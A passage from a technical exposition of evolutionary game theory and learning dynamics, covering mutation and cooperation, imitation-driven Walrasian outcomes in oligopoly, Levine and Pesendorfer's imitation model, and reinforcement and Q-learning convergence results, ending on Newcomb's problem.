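The same calculation explains the reversal that Binmore and Samuelson found in hawk-dove. The ratio of time spent in mixed states to time spent in one-strategy states is roughly the mutation rate times the length of mixed play after a mutation, and that length grows exponentially with the population. So if the population goes to infinity first, the mixed state takes all the weight, even if the mutation rate then goes to zero.

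If one revision in a million is a mutation, a population of 20 players spends 99.7% of its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy. With 50 players the share is about one eighth, and with 100 players it is almost zero.

### Cooperation that the rare-mutation limit misses

The reduction can also fail when no two strategies coexist stably. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated a repeated donation game, in which a player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Players chose how likely they were to cooperate after the other had cooperated and after the other had defected. With vanishing mutation, players cooperated little unless *b* was more than twice *c*. In populations of 100, mutation rates of 1% to 3% produced high cooperation even when *b* was well below 2*c*.

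A version with three strategies shows how. Some players always defect, some always cooperate, and some play generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives a defection 10% of the time. Cooperating costs a player 70% of the benefit it gives the other. Once defectors are gone, generous players and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so their shares drift at random. When unconditional cooperators become common, a single defector can take over. A lone generous player then earns less than the defectors, so generous players rarely return. At mutation rates below about 0.4%, the population therefore defects almost all the time.

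Mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6% keep a few defectors around at all times. Generous players then do strictly better than unconditional cooperators, which stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Mutation also keeps supplying generous players to a population of defectors, so they more often become numerous enough to do better than the defectors. Cooperation rises to about 90%. With still more mutation, random choice outweighs imitation and defection spreads again. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced the unconditional cooperators with a second copy of always defecting, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate. Defectors had therefore been taking over because of the drift, which happens while a cooperative population has no defectors. When mutation is rare, that can last a long time.

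Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried strategies at random far more often than the rare-mutation approximation allows. For 100 players, the less strict upper bound on the mutation rate is about 0.002.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended the simulations to much larger populations and to other games, including the stag hunt and hawk-dove (there called Snowdrift). With 100 players and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁴, many games stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 1% and two-round memory, nearly all reached the highest possible payoff, whether that required constant cooperation or taking turns. In donation games, cooperation remained high until the cost reached 99.7% of the benefit.

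More mutation shortens spells of defection in populations of any size. It also shortens spells of cooperation in a population of 100, but in one of 500 or 1,000 it leaves their length unchanged or increases it, up to the point where random choice takes over. Players who remember only the last round did worse in many hawk-dove games. They settled into long spells in which one player kept cooperating and the other kept defecting, and could not move from there to taking turns each round, which would have been stable and efficient.

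The result also depends on which mutants appear. Nowak's mutations favour probabilities near 0 and 1, and evolution was much less efficient without that bias. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* compares mutation patterns in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When every strategy could mutate into every other equally often, tit-for-tat did far better than the others over a wide range of settings. Nowak reports that García and Traulsen found less cooperation when mutation could reach some strategies more easily than others.

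Mutation does not always raise cooperation. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports a cooperation rate of 82.5% with no mutation and 75.6% with a mutation rate of 30%, in populations of 100. Each figure is an average of eight runs, with a standard error of up to four percentage points, so the decline may be chance. Cooperation was already high without mutation in that study, whereas the gains in the other two studies came in games where the population defected when mutation was rare.

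## Theorems on copying the most successful: competition and cooperation

In the processes of the last section, players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, whereas under imitate-the-best, a player who revises always adopts the strategy that earned the most in the latest round. In a large population, doing better than others usually means doing well, because one player's switch hardly changes what anyone else earns. But when only a few players face each other repeatedly, a player can also come out ahead by lowering the others' payoffs more than their own, and imitators will then copy a move that made everyone poorer.

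### A market with two firms

Two firms sell the same good. The price is 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If one firm makes *q* units, the other maximizes its profit by making (12 − *q*)/2. Both firms are doing this when each makes 4, which is the Cournot equilibrium. The price is then 7 and each firm's profit is 16.

Now one firm tries making 6. The price falls to 5 and the firm earns 12, less than before, but its rival, still making 4, earns only 8. The firms compare only the latest profits, so both make 6. The price then falls to 3, which only covers the cost, so both earn nothing.

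Imitation also keeps them there. If one firm cuts back to 3, its best reply, it earns 9 instead of nothing. But its rival earns 18, so the firm copies its rival and goes back to 6. Whenever one firm makes 6 and the other makes *q*, the firm making 6 earns more by (6 − *q*)². Both sell at the same price, which is above cost when *q* is below 6, so the firm making 6 earns more because it sells more. When *q* is above 6, the price is below cost, and the firm making 6 loses less because it sells less.

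The result depends on whom the firms watch. Suppose a thousand firms were paired at random in separate markets, each producing 4 units. A firm that tried 6 would earn 12 and its rival 8, but the other 998 firms would each earn 16, so firms that could see all the markets would keep producing 4.

### Vega-Redondo's theorem

Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that copying the most successful firms leads to the competitive outcome in general. Each period, firms copy a quantity that earned the highest profit in the previous period, but with a small probability *ε* a firm tries a random quantity instead. As *ε* goes to zero, the only stochastically stable state is the one where every firm makes the Walrasian quantity, which is the quantity firms would choose if they took the price as given (6 in the duopoly). According to *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025), the result holds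 if the firms are identical, the demand curve slopes down without flattening as output rises, and the cost of an extra unit never falls.

The proof generalises the duopoly calculation. In any mixture of Walrasian producers and firms making one other quantity, the Walrasian producers earn more. A single experiment can therefore move the market from any other common quantity to the Walrasian one, but cannot move it back. By Ellison's radius and coradius test, the expected wait to reach the Walrasian quantity is of order 1/*ε* however many firms there are. This is much shorter than the waits in coordination games where everyone meets everyone, so the market could reach the predicted outcome within a realistic time.

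The selected state is not a Nash equilibrium. Each of the two firms producing 6 units could earn 9 by cutting output to 3, but neither does so for long. The folk theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a population so large that one player's switch has no effect on the others.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the theorem to a class of games in which payoffs depend on a player's own action and a total over all players, such as contests for a prize and the use of a shared resource. Imitators in these games end up acting as if their own action had no effect on the total. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) finds that in two-player games, even a much cleverer opponent can do much better than an imitator only if the game resembles rock-paper-scissors.

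The Walrasian result depends on firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that with the slightest difference in costs, every state in which all firms make the same quantity keeps some weight in the long run. In the duopoly, suppose both firms make 6 and one has a unit cost of 2.99. If this firm tries 5.99, it earns about 0.12 and its rival 0.06, so the rival copies it and both make 5.99. If firms can vary output finely enough, a chain of such changes can take the market far below the Walrasian quantity. In Apesteguia and colleagues' experiments with people, the Walrasian outcome was still a good predictor.

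### Firms that remember

Vega-Redondo's firms compare only current profits. The firm that moved from 4 to 6 saw its own profit fall from 16 to 12, so a firm with any memory would notice that the move was a mistake. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) let firms copy the quantity that earned the most across the current period and a fixed number of earlier ones. If firms remember even one earlier period, every quantity from Cournot to Walras is stochastically stable.

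In the duopoly, those are the quantities from 4 to 6. When both firms make 5, each earns 10. A firm that tries 6 earns 6 while its rival earns 5, but both remember earning 10 and return to 5. A firm that tries 4 raises its profit to 12, but its rival earns 15 by making 5, so both return to 5. Outside this range, one experiment is enough to change the quantity the firms make. If both firms make 3, the quantity that maximises their joint profit, each earns 18. A firm that then tries 4 earns 20, which is more than it earned before and more than the 15 its rival earns, so the move succeeds.

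Within the range, a move in either direction takes two simultaneous experiments. If one firm raises its quantity slightly from 5 and the other lowers its quantity by the same amount, the price stays the same and the larger producer earns more than either did before, so both copy the larger quantity. If both lower their quantities together, both earn more and stay there. No quantity in the range is therefore harder to leave than any other.

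With three or more firms, output can't fall as directly, but it can reach the Cournot level by first rising above the Walrasian level. Three firms in the same market make 4 each at the Walrasian outcome and 3 each at the Cournot equilibrium. If one firm drops from 4 to zero while another rises to 6, the firm making 6 earns 12, and all three copy it. Total output is then 18 and every firm loses 18. If one firm now tries 3, it loses only 9, and the others follow it to the Cournot quantity.

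Alós-Ferrer assumed that all firms revise their output in every period. If firms could keep their output unchanged for long enough, they would forget the profits that protect the Cournot outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2017), in *Cournot vs. Walras*, also noted that the original result depended on specific assumptions about demand and costs and did not show how much time the market spends at each outcome in the range.

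Ding and colleagues let firms change how they learn as well as how much they produce. Some firms imitate the most successful firm, and others choose the best reply to the previous period's output. Occasionally a firm compares the average profit each firm has earned since adopting its rule, and it may switch to the rule with the best record. Suppose two firms have both been imitators for ten periods, each producing 6 and earning nothing. One switches to best reply by mistake, produces 3 and earns 9. Its rival earns 18 that period but has averaged only 1.6 over eleven periods, so it may adopt best reply too. If it does, both end up producing 4.

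The market can also move back to the Walrasian outcome. A firm that becomes an imitator by mistake at the Cournot equilibrium still makes 4 and earns 16, so the other firm may adopt imitation as well. A single experiment with 6 is then enough to take the market to Walras. If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, the only states that keep weight are best repliers at Cournot and imitators at Walras. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators making any common quantity from 4 to 8 also keep weight. Schipper had conjectured that imitators would eventually take over, because they earn more than best repliers when both are present.

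### Levine and Pesendorfer's model

Rewarding relative success can also produce cooperation, provided that players can tell who else uses their strategy and treat those players better than others. Levine and Pesendorfer (2001), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, studied *N* players who meet in random pairs. At each step one player, chosen at random, revises in one of three ways:

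- Almost always, the player makes a relative best response, choosing the strategy that does best against the current population among those that somebody already uses.
- With a probability proportional to a small number *ε*, the player copies a randomly chosen person, regardless of how well that person is doing.
- With probability *ε* raised to a power *k*, the player innovates by choosing at random from all strategies, used or not.

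The main assumption is that *k* is larger than *N*. As *ε* shrinks, the whole population then becomes far more likely to change strategy through random copying than a single player is to innovate.

By Theorem 1, only one-strategy states have positive probability in the invariant distribution in the limit as *ε* goes to zero. From any mixed population, at most *N* random imitations lead to a one-strategy state, with a probability of at least order *ε*ᴺ. Leaving a one-strategy state takes an innovation, with a probability of order *ε*ᵏ. Since *k* is larger than *N*, the probability of leaving becomes negligible relative to the probability of reaching one. The limit resembles the rare-mutation reduction of the previous section, but here the population size is fixed and the probability of copying a worse strategy also goes to zero.

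Levine and Pesendorfer compared strategies in pairs to determine which one-strategy state survives. Strategy A beats B if A earns more than B in every population that contains only these two and has at least as many A users as B users. They proved in Theorem 2 that if one strategy beats every other, then in a large enough population all the weight goes to the state where everyone uses that strategy.

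The proof compares the probabilities of moving between all-A and all-B. Let A beat B in a population of 100. To get from all-A to all-B, one player must innovate and at least 50 must then copy B at random, because A remains the better reply until B has 51 users. This has probability of order *ε*^(*k*+50) at most. In the other direction, one innovation and 49 random imitations are enough to give A 50 users, after which relative best responses take the population to all-A. This has probability of order *ε*^(*k*+49) or higher. The move to all-A is therefore more likely by a factor of at least order 1/*ε*, which grows without limit as *ε* approaches zero.

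In the stag hunt, hare beats stag, so the theorem again selects the risk-dominant convention. Winning every pairwise contest is a weaker requirement than the one used for error counting, which is that a strategy be the best reply whenever half the population uses it. A strategy A that wins all its pairwise contests can still do worse than some third strategy when a particular combination of opponents is present. But each new strategy needs its own innovation, so a strategy that loses to A will normally have died out before another can exploit its presence.

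Dominated strategies can still change the prediction. With the saboteurs from the earlier example added to the stag hunt, hare beats stag, stag beats sabotage, and sabotage beats hare, so Theorem 2 gives no prediction. We can get one for 100 players by counting the innovations and imitations each transition needs. An innovation and 13 imitations turn all-hare into all-sabotage, and a single stag hunter can then take over. Turning all-stag into all-hare needs an innovation and about 25 imitations, so the stag convention gets all the weight.

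### Recognising one's own kind

Levine and Pesendorfer then let each player receive a signal about the other before choosing an action. A strategy determines how its user responds to each signal and can also affect the signals others receive. They think of strategies as rules of thumb that people follow in many situations and that show in their behaviour, as when an honest person blushes while lying.

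In a prisoner's dilemma where helping lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4, two players who help each other earn 2 each. Each would earn 2 more by not helping, whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium neither helps and both earn nothing. If players can always tell whether the other uses the same strategy, one possible strategy is to help only those who do. In a population split evenly between players using this strategy and players who never help, the first group averages 1 and the second earns nothing. Levine and Pesendorfer proved that a strategy of this type weakly beats every other, so the long-run outcome is full cooperation.

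Their theorem also covers other games. When the strategy meets itself, it takes the action that is best for both players. Against any other strategy, it takes an action that guarantees its user at least as much as the opponent gets, even if both lose as a result. Several strategies may behave this way without recognising each other, and the population then occasionally moves from one version to another. During these transitions, users of different versions punish each other.

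Recognition may also be imperfect. Suppose the signal correctly reports "same" or "different" with probability *a*, whoever the players are. The winning strategy must do better than its rival in an evenly split population. Help given to a fellow user raises its average payoff, while help given to a rival raises the rival's. After each signal, the strategy that wins therefore chooses the action that maximises

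(probability of same − probability of different) × benefit to the other − own cost,

with the probabilities worked out as if half the population used another strategy. After "same", the difference between the probabilities is 2*a* − 1, and after "different" it is 1 − 2*a*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, helping after "same" is worthwhile only if 4(2*a* − 1) is more than 2, so the signal must be right more than 75% of the time. With less accurate signals, nobody helps, and the outcome is the static equilibrium. Adding a hostile action, which costs 1 and takes 4 from the other player, makes the outcome worse at intermediate accuracy.

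| How often the signal is right | After "same" | After "different" | Long-run payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 62.5% | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| 62.5% to 75% | Do nothing | Harm | −1.9 to −1.25 |
| Over 75% | Help | Harm | 0.25, rising to 2 |

At 70% accuracy, for example, harming players who seem different gives a net advantage, but helping players who seem the same does not. In an evenly split population, players who harm average a payoff of −1.1 and peaceful players average −1.4, so the harmful strategy spreads. Once everyone uses it, they still mistake each other for outsiders 30% of the time, and their payoff falls to −1.5. As in the duopoly, players copy a strategy that lowers their own payoff because it lowers their rivals' payoffs more.

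Levine and Pesendorfer gave an example with the same pattern. In the game above, raising accuracy from 60% to 65% lowers each player's payoff by 1.75, although the published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), summarises the result as greater efficiency with more accurate information. Cooperation can also disappear entirely if players using some strategy can pass as users of any other. Other players cannot then single them out for punishment, so in the long run everyone takes the action that sacrifices the least of their own payoff, and nobody helps.

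### Hawk-dove under Theorem 1

Theorem 1 also applies to hawk-dove, but the outcome it selects there is not an equilibrium. Relative best responses pull the population towards the half-and-half mixture, as the replicator dynamic does, but the weight on the mixture vanishes as *ε* goes to zero. With the payoffs used throughout, the all-hawk and all-dove states each get half the weight, by symmetry, although in either state a player who switched alone would do better. Players then earn −1 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of zero, compared with 1/2 in the mixture.

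This result depends on the assumption that innovation is much rarer than imitation. Getting from the mixture to a one-strategy state takes about *N*/2 random imitations in a row, so the mixture lasts for a time of order 1/*ε* raised to the power *N*/2. Restoring it by innovation takes a time of order 1/*ε* raised to the power *k*, which is longer because *k* is larger than *N*. If *k* were less than about *N*/2, the mixture would last longer than the time needed to restore it, and the long-run distribution would put all its weight on the mixture. The result also depends on limiting players to strategies already in use, since a true best response would immediately bring a hawk back into an all-dove population.

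Taken literally, the assumption implies that with 100 players and *ε* = 0.1, an innovation occurs less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ revisions. Unless innovation is extremely rare, a prediction limited to one-strategy states is wrong for hawk-dove.

Whether mixtures last also depends on what players can learn about each other. Block, Fudenberg and Levine compared two models of players who have limited memory and use social information. When players learn only how well others are doing, the process does not favour mixed equilibria over pure ones. With richer information, it can favour mixed equilibria, and if memory is long enough, overall play almost always comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

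## Theorems on reinforcement: learning from one's own payoffs

Unlike imitators, reinforcement learners need to know only their own payoffs. In most of these models, each player is a single learner who adjusts a mixed strategy after every round, so the state of the process is a list of the players' probabilities instead of the shares of a population playing each strategy.

### Three rules

Suppose a player in the stag hunt is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and this round hunts hare and earns 3. Three well-known learning rules give different probabilities that the player will hunt hare next time.

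The economist John Cross simplified Bush and Mosteller's theory into a rule that changes the probabilities directly. If the payoff is *u* and the step size is *θ*, the probability *x* of each action changes as follows:

chosen action: *x* → *x* + *θu*(1 − *x*)
every other action: *x* → *x* − *θux*

With *θ* = 0.1, the probability of hunting hare rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Ido Erev and Alvin Roth used a cumulative rule to explain behaviour in laboratory games. The player keeps a total for each action, called its propensity, and adds every payoff to the total of the action that earned it. The probability of an action is its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities. If both propensities were 10 and hare then earned 3, its probability would rise from 0.5 to 13/23, or 0.565. If both had been 100, the same payoff would have raised it only to 0.507, so experienced players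 change less.

In Q-learning the player keeps an estimate *Q* of what each action pays. After a round, the chosen action's estimate moves part of the way towards the payoff:

*Q* → (1 − *α*)*Q* + *αu*

Most theorems cover the version in which the player then applies the logit rule to these estimates, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*). The noise level *T* is called the exploration rate. If both estimates start at 2, with *α* = 0.1 and *T* = 1, the estimate for hare rises to 2.1 and the probability of choosing hare rises to 0.525.

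Under the first two rules, every positive payoff makes the action that earned it more likely, even if the other action would have paid more. The better action wins only because it gains faster. Under Q-learning, a payoff below the current estimate makes the action less likely. The first two rules require nonnegative payoffs (strictly positive for the cumulative rule), which a modeller can ensure by adding a constant to every payoff.

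### From Cross's rule to the replicator dynamic

Let *F*ᵢ be the average payoff of action *i* against the other players' current mixed strategies. With probability *x*ᵢ the player chooses *i*, which raises *x*ᵢ by *θF*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) on average. With probability *x*ⱼ the player chooses some other action *j*, which lowers *x*ᵢ by *θF*ⱼ*x*ᵢ on average. Adding these up gives an expected change of

*θx*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*)

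where *F̄* is the player's average payoff over all actions. This is the replicator dynamic with a step of size *θ*. Each player changes according to their own payoffs, so two learners follow the version with one population for each role.

The change in any one round is random, but the randomness averages out when steps are small. One unit of time in the equation corresponds to 1/*θ* rounds, so *t* units contain *t*/*θ* rounds. Each round has a random part of order *θ*, and together these add up to something of order √(*θt*), which goes to zero with *θ* for any fixed *t*. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) proved a counterpart of Kurtz's theorem for a slightly more general rule, in which the steps shrink instead of the population growing. Like Kurtz's theorem, it holds only up to a finite time chosen in advance.

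Börgers and Sarin found that the limit is different if their conditions on the learning rule fail. It then combines the replicator dynamic with probability matching, the tendency to choose options in proportion to how often they succeed.

The same derivation works for a large population of learners, each with their own mixed strategy. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, tracked the distribution of mixed strategies when everyone uses Cross's rule. They derived an equation for how that distribution changes over time, which includes the ordinary replicator dynamic as a special case.

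### Why the match ends

With a fixed step, the learners eventually leave the equation's path. If every payoff is at least some positive amount *m*, they converge to a pure profile with probability one. Each time a player repeats an action, the probability of doing anything else is multiplied by at most 1 − *θm*, so it shrinks fast enough that the player has a positive chance of repeating that action forever. In any state, each player has some action with probability at least one over the number of actions, so the chance that all players repeat their likeliest actions forever is always above some fixed positive number. Because this holds in every state, the players eventually settle on repeating one profile with probability one.

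In rock-paper-scissors, the equation's paths circle forever without reaching a pure profile. The learners' random steps move them from one loop to another, on average outwards. In expectation, each round lowers the logarithm of the product of all the probabilities by an amount of order *θ*². After about 1/*θ*² rounds the learners are far from the loop they started on, and each eventually repeats a single action, although at least one of them would gain by switching.

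The final action can even be strictly dominated. Suppose one action always pays 2, another always pays 1, and a learner is initially equally likely to choose either. If *θ* = 0.3, the learner has a 13% chance of choosing the worse action in the first round and never trying the other. The total chance of ending at the worse action is somewhat higher, because a learner can also end there after trying both. With *θ* = 0.01, that total is below one in a billion. Small steps make such mistakes rare, but only a step that shrinks over time or some continuing exploration eliminates them.

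Bauer and colleagues add a form of exploration to Cross's rule. After each round, the probabilities also move slightly towards a fixed mixed strategy that uses every action. This adds a term of strength *M* to the equation, with the same effect as mutation. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the closed loops become spirals. If the fixed mix is the equilibrium itself, the distance from equilibrium shrinks like e^(−*Mt*), so with *M* = 0.05 it halves about every 14 units of time.

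They proved that in contractive games, which include all zero-sum games, the learners return to any chosen neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium infinitely often if the mutation and the step size are small enough. The process may leave that neighbourhood between visits. It also tends towards a point near the equilibrium rather than the equilibrium itself, and bringing that point closer requires weaker mutation and slower learning.

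The repair does not work in every game. In three-player matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. The equal mix is unstable unless mutation is strong, and in simulations the learners circled it.

### Steps that shrink

The cumulative rule is Cross's rule with a step that falls over time. If the propensities sum to *S* and the player earns *u*, the probabilities change as under Cross's rule with *θ* = 1/(*S* + *u*). Since *S* grows by the player's payoff each round, the step in round *n* is of order 1/*n*.

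Steps of this size have an infinite sum, so the process can travel any distance even as the steps shrink. The sum of their squares is finite, which limits the total effect of luck, so the learners follow the equation closely late in the process. Mathematicians call the study of such processes stochastic approximation.

A player who earns more accumulates propensity faster, so their steps shrink faster and they learn more slowly. After *n* rounds a player's propensities add up to roughly *n* times their average payoff. The matching equation is therefore the replicator dynamic with each growth rate divided by the player's average payoff. John Maynard Smith used this adjusted form in biology. Adding a positive constant to one player's payoffs leaves the standard equation unchanged but slows that player's learning in the adjusted one.

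Shrinking steps alone do not guarantee that learners avoid bad actions. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that several earlier proofs had misapplied a theorem by Robin Pemantle. The theorem shows that a random process cannot converge to an unstable point if there is noise in every direction around it, but there is no noise at a pure profile because everyone repeats the same action.

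Their counterexample is a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, in which every player's step size in round *n* is about 1/(*nC*) for some constant *C*. In a game where one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, this variant can get stuck at the worse action when *C* is below 1. While a learner keeps earning 1, the probability of trying the better action falls like *n*^(−1/*C*). For such *C*, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner may never try the better action again.

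The cumulative rule narrowly avoids this. An action's propensity never falls, and the sum of propensities grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, so the probability of an untried action falls no faster than 1/*n*. Because the sum of 1/*n* is infinite, the learner tries every action infinitely often. Hopkins and Posch then show that the probability of an action with an above-average payoff cannot converge to zero. Once the action's propensity is large enough, the inverse of its probability tends to fall in each round, so the inverse cannot grow to infinity.

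The results for the cumulative rule all assume that every action starts with a positive propensity:

- In any game, the process has zero probability of converging to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, or to an equilibrium from which small disturbances grow at an exponential rate under the adjusted equation. With two players, the standard equation gives the same test. Hopkins and Posch proved this, but their result leaves open whether the process converges at all.
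- In two-player partnership games, where both players always receive the same payoff, and in games that become partnership games after simple rescaling, Hopkins and Posch showed that the process converges to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one, apart from exceptional cases such as ties.
- When all players use the rule, it eliminates dominated strategies, and then those that become dominated once others have gone. This comes from Beggs's *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005).
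- In two-player constant-sum games, Beggs also showed that average payoffs converge to the value of the game, which is the amount that each player can guarantee. The strategies themselves converge if the game has a unique equilibrium and this is either pure or, in a game with two actions each, mixed.

With suitable constants added to keep payoffs positive, two learners in the stag hunt end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare. In hawk-dove, one ends up a hawk and the other a dove. Which outcome they reach depends heavily on the first few rounds, when the learning steps are largest. Hopkins and Posch noted that one simple class was still open, the two-by-two games with a unique mixed equilibrium that become zero-sum only after rescaling. Rescaling changes the players' relative speeds, so the proof for constant-sum games does not carry over.

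Convergence can also be very slow. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the probability of the worse action eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

More information can make the cumulative rule worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) studies players who also see what their other actions would have earned and add those amounts to the propensities. Under the paper's conditions, play converges to a state in which the probability of each action is proportional to its expected payoff. If two actions have expected payoffs of 2 and 1, the player chooses the worse one a third of the time in the long run. The original rule avoids this because it reinforces only the chosen action, so actions that are already common gain more.

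Other ways of using accumulated payoffs do not have this fault. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, studied players who choose the mixed strategy that maximizes accumulated payoff minus a penalty for extreme probabilities. Under all such rules in continuous time, dominated strategies disappear and strict equilibria attract nearby paths, as under the replicator dynamic.

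### Q-learning with constant exploration

When the learning rate *α* is small, a standard approximation to Q-learning is the equation

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ[*F*ᵢ − *F̄* − *T*(ln *x*ᵢ − *L*)]

where *L* is the average of the logarithms of the player's probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves. The first part is the replicator dynamic. The second favours rare actions, and as *x*ᵢ approaches zero, −ln *x*ᵢ grows without limit, so no action can die out.

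The equation is at rest where *F*ᵢ − *T* ln *x*ᵢ is the same for every action, so *x*ᵢ is proportional to e^(*F*ᵢ/*T*). Such a state is called a smoothed equilibrium, or quantal response equilibrium. Players choose better actions more often, but choose every action sometimes. The state is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which players also value randomness, with weight *T*. A player with *k* actions therefore earns at most *T* ln *k* less than from a best reply. As *T* goes to zero, smoothed equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the original game.

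*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the Q-learning dynamics converge in every game if players explore enough. Let *δ* be the most that one player's switch of action can change the payoff another player gets from any given action, and let *N* be the number of players. If every player's exploration rate is above *δ*(*N* − 1), there is exactly one smoothed equilibrium, and every path that starts with all actions in use converges to it. The proof shows that the value added to payoffs for randomness makes the modified game strictly contractive.

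The bound can be far higher than necessary. In the stag hunt *δ* is 4, because a switch by the other player changes the payoff to stag from 4 to 0, so the theorem requires *T* to be above 4. At *T* = 4 choices are almost random, and players hunt stag about 42% of the time. But the stag hunt is a potential game, so the equation converges at every exploration rate, and solving for the smoothed equilibria gives only one whenever *T* is above about 0.28. At *T* = 1 players hunt stag 6% of the time.

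When *T* is below 0.28, there are three smoothed equilibria, two of them stable, and the starting point matters again. At *T* = 0.25, players who start by hunting stag almost always settle at about 97% stag. Players who begin with high exploration and reduce it slowly are already near all-hare when the second stable state appears, so they stay there. Slowly falling exploration therefore selects the risk-dominant convention, as rare mistakes do. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found a similar threshold in numerical experiments. Q-learning always converged to a single state when exploration was above the threshold, and to one of several when exploration was below it and the players' payoffs were positively correlated.

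Whether learning becomes harder to stabilise as players are added, as the factor *N* − 1 suggests, depends on how many of the others affect each player. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) considers players who interact only with their neighbours in a network and gives conditions for convergence that do not depend on the total number of players.

Competitive games need much less exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that in zero-sum games between players on a network, any positive amount is enough if every player explores. In its seven-player example, several outcomes remained possible when only some players explored.

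Players can be worse off when their play converges. Hussain and colleagues give a condition under which players earn more in total when play never settles than at the equilibrium, and in their experiments payoffs fell as exploration pushed them towards the equilibrium.

These theorems are about the equation, which uses average payoffs, while an actual learner sees one random payoff at a time. Bauer and colleagues tested frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a version designed to follow the equation, on rock-paper-scissors games with three, five and nine actions. It approached the equilibrium with three actions, but some runs with five and nine settled elsewhere. Their own rule, which is simpler and has a proof for random payoffs, approached the equilibrium in all three games. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning might also have done so with other settings, but there is no theorem for choosing them.

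### Aspirations

In a prisoner's dilemma, the cumulative rule leads to mutual defection because cooperation is strictly dominated. Learners who are content with a satisfactory payoff, called their aspiration, can do better. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two such learners in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*. Each player changes action only after earning less than their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Unlike Binmore and Samuelson's dissatisfied players, they do not copy anyone.

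In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Suppose both players aspire to 1.5, and a player who earns less switches actions with probability equal to one third of the shortfall. Mutual cooperation is then the only state in which both players are satisfied, so once they reach it they never leave. Two defectors each fall short by 0.5, so each switches with probability 1/6. If only one switches, the new cooperator earns nothing and soon returns to defecting. If both switch in the same round, which happens with probability 1/36, they cooperate from then on. Starting from mutual defection, reaching mutual cooperation takes 56 rounds on average.

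With fixed aspirations, the result depends on their level. Players with aspirations below 1 are satisfied with mutual defection too, and players with aspirations above 2 are no longer satisfied with mutual cooperation. Karandikar and colleagues let each player's aspiration move gradually towards the payoffs that player has received, with occasional random shocks. They showed that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, the players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

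Mutual defection can persist, because two defectors may lower their aspirations to 1 and stop trying anything else. But a single shock can move the players from defection to cooperation, while moving them back takes more than one. Suppose both are defecting and one player's aspiration jumps above 1. That player may try cooperating, and the other then earns 3 for a while and comes to expect more than 1. When both are defecting again, neither is satisfied, and they can end up switching to cooperation together. Suppose instead that both are cooperating and one player's aspiration jumps above 2. That player may defect, and the other then defects as well. Both now earn 1 while still aspiring to about 2, so both keep switching until they cooperate again.

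Players who remember past rounds have another way to sustain cooperation. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, considered learners who adjust whole strategies for a repeated game, such as tit-for-tat, under the replicator dynamic and related rules. If players can see each other's past actions, the learners can reach any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. For each such combination, some strategies that produce it attract a positive share of starting points, though the theorem does not establish how large that share is. The theorem covers both collusion and competition between pricing algorithms.

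### When payoffs depend on the learner's own probabilities

In all these games, a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions. It can also depend directly on the player's mixed strategy, if others can predict it. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

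Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what the opaque box already contains. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by their expected payoff given that you take them, so it recommends taking only the opaque box, which is usually full for people who do that.

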